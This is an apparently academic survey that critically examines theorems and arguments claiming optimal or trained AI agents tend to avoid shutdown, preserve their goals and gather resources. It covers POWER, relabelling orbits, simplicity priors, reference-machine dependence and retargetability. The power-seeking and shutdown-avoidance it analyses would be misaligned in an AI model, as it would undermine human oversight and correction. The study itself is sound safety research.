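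The comparison with shutdown can fail when $\gamma$ is below 1, although Thorstad presents it as holding at every discount rate. Suppose $\gamma = 1/2$ and the eight states are assigned penalties of −1, −10, −100 and so on down to −10,000,000, in some order. Of the 40,320 possible assignments, 19,488 (48%) favour shutdown, 12,768 (32%) favour the right room and 8,064 (20%) favour the left room. An agent that enters a room can't avoid two different penalties, one at the entrance and one further in, and the larger is usually worse than the single penalty for being off. The entrance matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but how close to 1 $\gamma$ must be for the comparison to hold depends on the rewards.

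### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

The theorems require one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other. Suppose the door to the right room jams 1% of the time and the door to the left room never does. No exchange of states can make the two rooms match, so the theorems no longer apply, although we would expect nearly the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues say that irregular chance events make the condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. The theorems also assume that the agent observes the state fully and follows an optimal policy. The extra options must carry no penalty, since even a small penalty can change which choice is optimal for most utility functions.

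An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one position leads to three possible final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to only two of those three and has a POWER of 2/3. An agent can reach the two shared states sooner from the second position, so it chooses that position if its favourite is one of them. Only the remaining third of agents choose the position with more POWER. The example also shows that "optimal agents tend to seek POWER" is not true by definition.

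The step from shutdown to resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. A proof would have to show that an agent with more resources can reach a copy of every lasting situation it could have reached without them, and that the time, risk and resistance involved in getting them don't outweigh the gain. Their model has no other agents who could resist.

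Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong premise for an argument about catastrophe. That premise explains why people might be unable to stop an agent that is already trying to disempower them, but not why an agent would try. He adds that POWER is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. Both points are correct. The conjecture about resources would answer only the first, and only if the agent had to take enough resources to disempower people.

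He also doubts that we can learn much about any one member of an orbit from the orbit as a whole. Suppose an agent gives a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner state on the left, 1 to each inner state on the right, and 0 to the start and the entrances. If agents maximise average reward, shutdown is strictly best under only 321 (19%) of the 1,680 ways to reassign these rewards. But this agent will shut down, because it maximises the rewards it actually has. To conclude that it could easily have turned out differently, we need to know how it came to have these rewards, which the theorems don't model.

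### Relabelled lotteries in a decision tree

Tarsney applies relabelling to utility functions that rank the final outcomes of a decision tree, so his agents don't have to add up rewards over time. His Proposition 3 says that if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery in S into one that T offers, a random agent is at least as likely to choose T as S. By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to prefer S or its relabelled copy, and any other lotteries T offers can't make the agent less likely to choose T.

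But the extra lotteries may make no difference. Suppose S offers only the lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. T offers 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and also offers 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses S, and every agent with the opposite preference chooses T. The additional lottery makes T better only for agents that would have chosen it anyway, so the probability of choosing T remains one half.

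Proposition 4 gives a condition that rules this out. If T's option set has a relabelled copy of S in its interior, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose T. For example, suppose S offers only the lottery with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In T, the agent starts from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and can move up to 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. If it moves probability from its worst outcome to its best, it prefers T whenever

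$$0.3\,(u_1 - u_2) < 0.05\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min})$$

Every agent that likes outcome 2 at least as much as outcome 1 meets this condition, and so do those that prefer outcome 1 only slightly. A regular distribution gives the agents with this slight preference positive probability, so T's share is more than half. With independent uniform utilities, its share is 5/9, or about 56%. If the agent can move only 0.01 of probability, the share falls to 51%.

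Agents that strongly prefer outcome 1 still choose S, so the convergence is strict but not absolute. (Tarsney illustrates this with a choice between two certain outcomes out of at least four. That option set is only a line segment and has no interior, so his example doesn't meet his own condition, but the conclusion is correct.)

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and symmetric about a common mean. In a one-off decision, he also counts the act as part of its outcome, so no two acts share an outcome. Any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one. An act must beat each of the others to be chosen, so no act has more than a 50% chance of being chosen.

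Within that limit, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If utilities also follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an act $A$ has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if the agent chooses $A$. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes and 1/10 for one with a hundred. The more an act's expected utility varies, the more often it is the best. If one act has a certain outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes, the agent chooses the certain one with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 30%.

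This bias depends heavily on the outcomes' utilities being independent. The average of a hundred independent utilities is nearly always close to the mean. But if an agent cares only about paperclips and all hundred outcomes contain the same number of them, the utilities are equal, and the act is as predictable for this agent as one with a single outcome.

The bias can be much larger when the agent makes several choices in succession. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Suppose there are ten prizes whose utilities are independent draws from one distribution. Nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and each plan is equally likely to lead to the best prize, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%. This holds for a "resolute" agent, which chooses a complete plan and keeps to it, and for a "sophisticated"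 one, which predicts what it will choose later and decides accordingly. Gallow warns that the size of the bias may differ between the two kinds of agent in other decisions.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. If it cares only about whether it ends up with $a$ or $b$, there is a 50% chance that it strictly prefers to keep its desires, and otherwise it is indifferent. If it may also care about the change itself, it compares "change and get $a$" with the better of "keep and get $a$" and "keep and get $b$". Gallow concludes that it then keeps its desires with probability above 50%. Under his assumptions this probability can't exceed 75%, and it is 2/3 if all three utilities come from the same distribution.

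Gallow denies that these biases add up to a drive for power. An agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. If the agent is very disruptive, even its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction. A plan to eliminate humanity may depend on how people respond, which is hard to predict. A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Most of its plans begin with roulette, so a resolute agent with random desires will probably play.

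The roulette example shows that an option can leave more choices open without being safer, but it does so by making the safe option end all further choice. An agent that stays alive usually goes on choosing, so surviving usually gives it more choices later. Gallow accepts that keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and that an agent might resist shutdown if people meant to change its desires. He replies that people may also help it satisfy those desires, so whether it would turn against them depends on details of the situation that don't follow from assuming its desires are random.

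### Why no ranking by power is complete

All these results leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that this is unavoidable if we assume only symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity. His proof uses the choice between ruling out any one of three outcomes and raising the probability of any one of them to 3/5, which divides agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. An agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1 gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling one out and 4/5 by raising one, whereas an agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 gets 1/2 by ruling one out and 3/5 by raising one.

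Relabelling doesn't help here, because both options treat the three outcomes alike. All three members of the first function's orbit favour ruling out, and all three members of the second's favour raising. Which option the majority favours therefore depends on the weight given to each orbit, and symmetry constrains only how weight is divided within an orbit.

A distribution confined to either orbit would not be regular, so we give one orbit 99% of the weight, divided equally, and draw the remaining 1% uniformly from the whole cube. Two thirds of uniformly drawn agents rule something out, so the overall share that does is 99.7% if the first orbit has the 99%, and 0.7% if the second has it. A complete ranking must place one option above the other or rank them equal. If it places either one higher, then under one of these distributions nearly every agent chooses the other. If it ranks them equal,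 even weak convergence would require agents to choose each exactly half the time, which they do under neither distribution.

A numerical measure of power can't avoid this. Tarsney considers averaging, over every event (set of outcomes), the highest probability the agent could give that event. Ruling out scores 0.6875 and raising scores 0.65, so ruling out counts as more powerful, yet an agent that values only one outcome chooses to raise that outcome's probability. Such an agent wants the power to make a rare success more likely, whereas an agent that is content with most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few bad ones. If an agent's utilities cluster near 0 and near 1, it mainly wants an outcome in the upper cluster and cares little which one. To predict which kind of power a random agent will choose, we need to know how common each kind of utility function is.

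## Weighting computable utility functions by simplicity

Relabelling shows which option the majority of an orbit favours, but a claim about "most" computable utility functions also depends on how much weight each function gets. A simplicity prior assigns a weight to every function by giving each program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Members of the same orbit then get different weights, so a majority of the members may not have a majority of the weight.

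### Turner's conjecture

In his exchange with Ngo about uniformly drawn utility functions, Turner added that under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions, those that favour seeking power might have most of the weight. He gave no proof, and nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation since.

The conjecture has some intuitive support. A short program is too short to score each history separately, so it has to apply a simple rule to all of them. "The number of paperclips at the end" is such a rule, and an agent can usually score higher on it with more energy. A function that rewards one arbitrary sequence of 1,000 presses on two buttons has to contain the sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits, so its weight is about $2^{-1000}$.

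But some action sequences have short descriptions, such as "press A every time" or "do nothing". If outcomes include the agent's actions, the policy-matching functions for these sequences have short programs too. Turner later agreed that, for utility functions over action histories, a simplicity prior would change the numbers but there would still be no convergence. The conjecture is more plausible for utility functions that depend only on physical results.

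Ties are a further complication, because a constant utility function has a very short program in most languages and so gets a lot of weight, but it ranks no outcome above another. Consider a choice between position S, which closes off options, and position T, which leaves more open. To exclude ties, let $W_S$ be the total weight of the utility functions that rank S strictly above T, and $W_T$ the total weight of those that rank T strictly above S. The conjecture for this choice is that $W_T > W_S$.

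### What relabelling costs

Write $K(f)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose $f$ exchanges some outcomes, and we have a program for a utility function $u$. We get a program for the relabelled function by putting two things in front of it: a program for $f$, and $c$ bits of instructions to relabel the outcome before evaluating it. The new program is $K(f)+c$ bits longer. We can do this with every program for $u$, so the weights $w$ satisfy

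$$w(u \circ f) \ge 2^{-K(f)-c}\, w(u)$$

If $f$ turns every utility function that prefers S into one that prefers T, adding up these inequalities gives $W_T \ge 2^{-K(f)-c}\,W_S$. The factor is 1 when all members of an orbit have equal weight, but about one in a million if relabelling adds 20 bits to a function's description.

Turner published a bound of this form. He first claimed that the constant was the same for every environment, because a single program could search any environment for a suitable exchange. He withdrew the claim because the search program needs a description of the environment, and the bits in that description count toward the program's length. If they didn't, every string would have almost no complexity, since a program could take the string as its input and return it. The bound therefore weakens as the environment gets more complicated.

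We could avoid this by measuring program length as if every program already had a description of the environment. But the weight of a utility function would then vary with the agent's situation, whereas a universality claim uses one weighting for all the situations it covers.

Many copies of S inside T might seem to make up for the cost of relabelling. Suppose S leads to outcome 1 and T offers a choice among $n$ others, and let $f_i$ exchange outcome 1 with the $i$th of these. A function that prefers S then has $n$ relabelled versions, each with a different favourite outcome. No function is counted twice, so we can add the bounds:

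$$W_T \ge 2^{-c}\, W_S \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{-K(f_i)}$$

The shortest programs for the exchanges form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality the sum is at most 1. The right-hand side is then at most $2^{-c}\,W_S$, however many copies T contains. If $c$ is 10, the best lower bound this argument could give for $W_T$ is about a thousandth of $W_S$. More copies add more terms, but specifying which copy is meant also takes more bits. Picking out one of 1,024 copies, for example, takes about 10 bits, which divides each term by about 1,024.

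The general bound is unpublished, but a commenter made the same point about copies with descriptions of equal length. Another researcher had suggested that each utility function that doesn't lead to power-seeking has many relabelled versions that do, all only slightly more complex. The commenter replied that specifying one of $N$ versions takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. The researcher added a term for those bits but still thought the conclusion was similar. He withdrew the claim only after the commenter pointed out that the supposedly small constant also has to cover a description of the environment.

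The conjecture may still be true. The bound assumes that the relabelled function has no program shorter than the one we constructed, but it may have a much shorter one. Many functions may also prefer T without being relabelled versions of any function that prefers S. $W_T$ could therefore be far larger than $W_S$, but we can't prove that with this argument.

Turner left open another route, which starts from the fact that at least half of every orbit favours T. A few simple members can have most of an orbit's weight, so this route works only if the members that favour T include enough simple ones. He thought that they surely couldn't all be complicated. But if a function gives ten outcomes ten different utilities, its orbit has 3,628,800 members. Only 65,535 strings are shorter than 16 bits, so fewer than 2% of the members can have a program that short. The members that favour T might all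 be among the other 98%.

A weak bound may still be enough for a less ambitious comparison. Another commenter proposed comparing functions that favour power with those that capture what humans value. Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest function that prefers S has a 30-bit program, relabelling adds 15 bits, and the shortest program for human values has 50 bits. Some function that prefers T then has a program of at most 45 bits, which gets at least 32 times the weight of the 50-bit program. But the relabelling has to include a description of the environment, and for the real world that could take more bits than human values do.

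### Description length and the number of outcomes

A simplicity prior can favour either option. Suppose each agent wants exactly one outcome, so its utility function is 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. The program for each function contains a description of the outcome and instructions that are the same for every such function. If we count only the shortest program for each function, an outcome with a $d$-bit description therefore gets a relative weight of $2^{-d}$.

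Let S lead to an outcome with a 5-bit description, which has a weight of 1/32, or about 0.031. T offers a choice among 1,000 other outcomes, whose descriptions all have the same length:

| Bits for each outcome in T | Total weight of T's 1,000 outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.488 | T ahead by about 16 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.244 | T ahead by about 8 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.0305 | Almost even |
| 20 | 0.00095 | S ahead by about 33 to 1 |

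With equal weights, T would be ahead by 1,000 to 1 in every row. Under a simplicity prior, having 1,000 times as many outcomes makes up for only about 10 extra bits of description. In general, $n$ outcomes of $L$ bits outweigh a single outcome of $d$ bits only if $\log_2 n$ is greater than $L-d$.

Tarsney's symmetry condition fails here because exchanging a 5-bit outcome with a 20-bit one changes a function's weight by a factor of 32,768. This means his results about relabelled option sets don't apply. His results about option sets that contain or surround one another still apply, because they compare the positions for every utility function and don't depend on symmetry.

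A simplicity prior also changes the result for Turner's webcam. When he drew utilities independently for each history of observations, the chance that dying was better was about one in $10^{196}$. But an agent that dies sees the same picture at every later step, which makes its history very simple. If a 60-bit program computes the function that assigns utility only to this history, that function gets at least $2^{-60}$ of the total weight, or about one in $10^{18}$. By contrast, fewer than one in 2,000 of the $10^{196}$ histories open to a surviving agent can have a description shorter than 640 bits. Most of the weight may still favour surviving, because a surviving agent can also produce simple histories, for example by flipping pixel 2 at every step.

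Whether the outcome of shutting down has a short description depends on the description language. If the language has a word for "off", then "the machine is off" takes only a few bits. If it describes outcomes by listing the position of every atom, describing a machine that is off takes about as many bits as describing one that is running. A defender of the conjecture has to show that enough of the outcomes an active agent can reach have short descriptions, not just that there are many of them.

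### A reference machine for every exception

Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of how program length depends on the reference machine. On an ordinary reference machine, the shortest program for a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has about a million bits. But we can build a new machine that prints this string when its program is 0. If the program begins with 1, the new machine ignores that bit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It can still run every program with one extra bit, but the random string now has a one-bit program and a weight of more than one half.

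Müller didn't apply this construction to utility functions, but we can. Take any computable utility function $u$ that prefers S, such as the one that values only a wreck. On the new machine, 0 is a program for $u$, and every old program gets a 1 in front of it. Let $w(u)$ be the weight of $u$ on the old machine and $\Omega$ the total weight of all the programs there that compute utility functions. After we divide by the new total, the share of $u$ is

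$$\frac{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 w(u)}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Omega} = \frac{1+w(u)}{1+\Omega}$$

This share is more than one half because $\Omega$ is at most 1 and $w(u)$ is positive. If $\Omega$ is 0.2, the share is over 83%. So on this machine, most of the weight favours S, whatever the other utility functions prefer.

A majority for T on every reference machine therefore requires that no function in the class prefer S. Even the weaker claim that at least some fixed positive share of the weight favours gathering resources on every machine is false if one function in the class favours something else. If we put 1111 in front of the old programs instead of a single 1, they have a total weight of at most 1/16, and $u$ has a share of at least 8/9. With longer prefixes, the share that prefers T can be as small as we like.

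Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, normally avoid this difficulty by proving only results that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice, which determines probabilities only up to a constant factor. If each of two machines can run the other's programs with a translator of at most 100 bits, their weights for any function differ by a factor of at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A factor that large could reverse even a majority of 99% to 1%, which is a ratio of only 99.

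### Arbital's count on a modified language

Arbital counts the programs of 20 to 1,000 bits that pass its tractability filter, rather than weighting programs by length. But if the language ignores anything after the end of a program, the two methods give almost the same result. A 50-bit program then has $2^{950}$ versions of length 1,000, which differ only in the ignored part. They make up a fraction $2^{-50}$ of all 1,000-bit strings, which is the weight of a 50-bit program under a simplicity prior. Python has this feature, because it ignores whatever follows a # on the same line.

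Müller's construction works here too. We change the language so that any string beginning with 0 computes $u$, while a string beginning with 1 runs the rest as a program in the original language. Half of the strings from 20 to 1,000 bits now compute $u$. If $u$ is tractable, all of these pass the filter, so they make up at least half of the strings that pass. If the best policy for $u$ also lies outside $X$, then at most half of the strings that pass compute functions whose best policy lies inside $X$, well below Arbital's 90%.

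Arbital's requirement that the programming language be simple excludes artificial rules that favour complicated utility functions, but not rules that favour simple exceptions, which are the most likely to threaten the claim. The rule added to the modified language is short when $u$ is short. For example, if the language already has a word for "wreck", a rule that gives 1 to a wreck and 0 to everything else would add little to the language's definition.

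### Bad priors over environments

The choice of machine causes a similar problem for AIXI's prior, which weights environments by program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs reference machines that make AIXI behave badly.

On the first machine, an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps is indifferent between all policies. Suppose it chooses 0 or 1 at each step. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and reverses the agent's choice at each step where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so whatever the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of $m$ actions. The agent therefore expects the same observations and rewards from every policy.

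This construction works for goals other than reward. If a utility function depends only on the first $m$ observations, every policy has the same expected utility and therefore zero shortfall. So there is no convergence for such functions, however we weight them.

The second construction makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose. Given a computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever after it first departs. They give this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the original mixture of environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% confident that departing from $\pi$ would be disastrous. Rewards are at most 1, so departing is worth at most 0.0099, and the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.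 It never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations while it follows $\pi$.

These machines also undermine Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

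Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. If a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of errors made by a predictor with a simplicity prior is at most a constant multiple of the program's length, and a different machine adds only a constant to that bound. These extra errors matter less as more bits arrive. With utility functions, we compute the share once and no later evidence corrects the weighting, so the effect of the choice remains.

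### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove this dependence by weighting the machines themselves. He reasoned that an unnatural machine is hard for other machines to imitate. The machine with the built-in random string can imitate the ordinary one using one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

He turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit of its program, it behaves like some machine on the rest of the program, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to either one with equal probability. If only one bit does, the walk moves to the machine it leads to. He hoped that the walk would spend a definite long-run fraction of its time at each machine, which could serve as that machine's weight.

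The walk has no such long-run distribution. Müller constructs an endless series of machines $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ turns into $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1-2^{-i}$ after reading $i$ bits. These probabilities multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever and never returning. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each imitates many slightly changed copies of itself.

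Some smaller sets of machines do have a long-run distribution, but none is uniquely natural. Applying the same computable permutation to the output of every machine in such a set gives another set with the same properties. Müller interprets the permutation as renaming the objects that the outputs describe, and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity.

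For utility functions, renaming the objects means relabelling the outcomes. This connects Müller's result with the orbit argument, a connection neither he nor Turner discusses. Suppose $W_S$ is greater than $W_T$ on some machine, and an exchange $f$ turns every function that prefers S into one that prefers T. If we apply $f$ to the outcomes on that machine, each function's old weight passes to its relabelled version, and $W_T$ becomes greater than $W_S$. With finitely many outcomes, therefore, at least as many of the relabelled machines give T the greater weight as give S the greater weight.

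Suppose, for example, that each agent wants a single outcome, S leads to outcome 1, and T offers outcomes 2 and 3. The three descriptions have lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. S has more total weight than T only if outcome 1 has the one-bit description, because 1/2 is greater than 1/4 + 1/8. This happens in two of the six ways to assign the descriptions, and T has more weight in the other four.

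If we had no idea which outcomes have short descriptions, we would have some reason to expect a majority for T, but we usually have some idea. For example, a language that people use to describe machines will have a short word for "off", so we know that the language is not a random member of its orbit.

### Claims that hold on every machine

Some claims about weight hold on every reference machine. If T's option set contains S's and a further lottery, $W_T$ is positive and $W_S$ is zero, because some computable function prefers T and no function prefers S. If T's option set surrounds S's, every non-constant function prefers T, so T has all the weight once we exclude constant functions.

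Another result, which doesn't come from the literature, concerns a sequence of situations. Suppose that for every utility function in the class, the best policies gather resources in all but finitely many of the situations. Then the share of the weight on functions that favour gathering resources approaches 1 along the sequence, whichever machine defines the weights. The class is countable, so for any share below 1, such as 99%, some finite set of functions has at least that share of the weight. Beyond some point in the sequence, all the functions in that set favour gathering resources.

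The condition is also necessary. If the best policies for some function fail to gather resources in infinitely many of the situations, Müller's construction produces a machine on which that function has most of the weight, so the share can't approach 1.

For example, suppose an agent in T can take any lottery available in S, reduce every probability by 1%, and give the freed 1% to any outcome it chooses. Reaching T carries a risk of a bad outcome, which is 1% in the first situation and halves in each situation after that. We include only bounded utility functions for which S is not already as good as the best outcome. We cannot guarantee in any situation that all agents move to T, because some may have too little to gain. But each agent moves once the risk is small enough. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that values S at 0.99 moves by the eighth situation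 at the latest. The share of agents that move therefore approaches 1 on every machine, at a rate that depends on the machine.

### Defending a particular weighting

To claim a majority in a single situation when the class contains exceptions, we have to choose and defend a weighting. One way is to fix a programming language. Hutter suggested requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can run each other's programs using short translators. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The test also fails to exclude the machines that matter most. Their machine that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ can run ordinary programs with 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. For the reference machine to run that machine's programs, the translator has to describe $\pi$, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is "do nothing".

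A large enough majority can remain a majority after a small change of language. If two machines can translate each other's programs with at most $b$ extra bits, the weight of each function changes by a factor of at most $2^b$, so the ratio of $W_T$ to $W_S$ changes by a factor of at most $2^{2b}$. With 10-bit translators, a majority of more than about a million to one on the first machine is still a majority on the second. But $W_T$ can be a million times $W_S$ only if no exception has a program shorter than about 20 bits, and translators between real programming languages are usually far longer than 10 bits.

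Another remedy is to restrict the class of utility functions. If the restriction removes every exception, the weighting no longer matters, but excluding functions because they don't favour gathering resources would make the claim circular. A better restriction describes only what the agent values, so that whether gathering resources helps depends on the environment. For instance, we could include only functions that rise with the number of objects of some kind, and then show that an agent in a given environment can always make more of any such object if it gathers more energy. This would be a real theorem about that environment. It wouldn't cover agents that need only 40 units of energy or want a wreck, so we would have to argue that the agents of interest aren't like that.

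A simplicity prior doesn't yet resolve Thorstad's objection that the existing theorems are too weak to support the argument for catastrophic risk. It is more realistic than weighting every relabelling equally, but the majority result within each orbit no longer applies, and nobody has proved a new one to replace it.

The remaining remedy is to derive the weighting from how people make agents. If a factory built 60 paperclip agents and 40 wreck agents, 60% of them would connect the power in the workshop, and the calculation wouldn't need a reference machine. Turner and Tadepalli took a step in this direction by studying a range of ways to make decisions, including some that involve learning from the environment. They found that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them towards different results, and that this is enough to produce a tendency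 to seek power. Their result doesn't require agents to be optimal, but it still needs a weighting over the settings. Turner later called it unrealistic to assume that people who might specify a utility function might also specify every relabelling of it.

The way people make agents could also justify a simplicity prior for some of them. If designers write an agent's utility function by hand, it has to be short enough to write, and its length should be measured in the language they use, including that language's libraries. A library that recognises paperclips makes "count the paperclips" a very short program, and a library of safety rules could do the same for "never disable the off switch". If an agent acquires its goals through training, the weight of a utility function should be the probability that training produces it, and the length of its shortest program is at best a rough guide to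 that probability.

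## Applying a theorem to a particular agent

A universality theorem gives the share of a class of utility functions for which the best policy gathers resources. We need three more premises to predict from that share what a particular trained system will do. The weighting over utility functions must describe how the system's goals arose. The system must pursue those goals well enough to find a policy that is optimal or close to it. And the theorem must cover the situation the system faces. Suppose the share is 90% and we give each premise an 80% chance. The probability that all three hold is then at least 40%, so the theorem supports a prediction of at least 36%. The true chance may be higher, because a system can also gather resources for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

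### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a precisely defined form of retargetability.

The settings $\theta$ can be a utility function, a reward function or anything else with parts that we can permute, and an orbit is now the set of all permuted versions of some settings. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that an agent with settings $\theta$ brings about an outcome in the set $A$. The agent favours $B$ over $A$ if $f(B \mid \theta) > f(A \mid \theta)$. Its decision-making is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, we can find $n$ permutations such that:

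1. each permutation turns any settings that favour $A$ into settings that favour $B$;
2. the new settings are also among those we are considering;
3. two different permutations never produce the same new settings.

Every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$. The proof is the earlier pairing argument, except that each setting that favours $A$ now has $n$ partners of its own.

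Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose he is a satisficer, an agent that chooses at random among all the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways:

| Threshold | Assignments that favour death | Even | Assignments that favour fruit | Average chance of death |
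|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1/3 |

With a threshold of 10, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. Lowering the threshold spreads the deaths over more of the assignments but leaves the average at one third. The average doesn't change because the rule depends only on an outcome's utility, so each outcome is chosen equally often over a whole orbit. The same holds for an agent that picks the worst outcome, or one that is more likely to pick better outcomes. Making an agent less ambitious in this way therefore doesn't remove the tendency to stay alive.

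The theorem does not apply to some decision rules. An agent that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable towards fruit, because changing its settings does not change what it does. Turner's more useful example is an agent that imitates people instead of evaluating outcomes.

An agent's settings don't have to describe goals. Turner and Tadepalli include an agent with a single setting from 1 to 6, which dies on 1 and survives on every other number. It is 5-retargetable from death to survival. But we could also build an agent that survives on 1 and dies on the other five, which would be 5-retargetable from survival to death. We therefore have to establish retargetability for each machine, and the resulting majority is a majority of that machine's settings.

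### Why competence matters

Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If the only way to reach a piece of fruit is to make five correct moves in a row, with four possible directions each time, an agent that moves at random has a 1/1024 chance of reaching it.

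Learning systems have the same limitation. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, players explore a temple and collect items. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room under any of the reward functions in question. If an algorithm can reach a sword in another room, a designer can redirect an agent that stays in the first room for a key by swapping the rewards for the key and the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

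This gives a reason to expect convergence to increase with ability, but it depends on what training explores. In another of Turner's examples, only two of an agent's trillion possible actions lead to one of the three outcomes. Although the three outcomes look alike on a diagram, a learner that tries a hundred actions will almost certainly never find that one, so giving it the highest reward changes nothing.

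Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build agents that seek power against human interests. The results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match ours, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. They are also less worrying if designers can redirect only the agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes. To connect the settings with a trained agent's goals, they suppose that different reward functions would instil different goals, but they label this assumption as speculation.

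### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model how those goals might arise. They assume that a trained agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training were optimal.

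One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior was compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. It has never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so they treat the rewards for those states as unconstrained by training. Exchanging two of these rewards turns one compatible function into another. (This also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. If it repeatedly walked past a door, its behaviour rules out functions that give a huge reward for the room behind it.)

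Suppose the agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. A room's reward counts $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$ times, but the reward for shutting down counts only once, because the model ends there. The agent therefore shuts down only if that reward is at least ten times the largest room reward.

Let the four rewards be 100, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to shutdown and the three rooms, and the agent shuts down in the six where shutdown has the 100. In each of these six, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any room makes the agent stay active. Three quarters of the assignments therefore lead it to avoid shutdown. In general, if the agent can keep returning to any of $n$ states and gives enough weight to the future, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

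Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent gives enough weight to future rewards;
- it can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new state.

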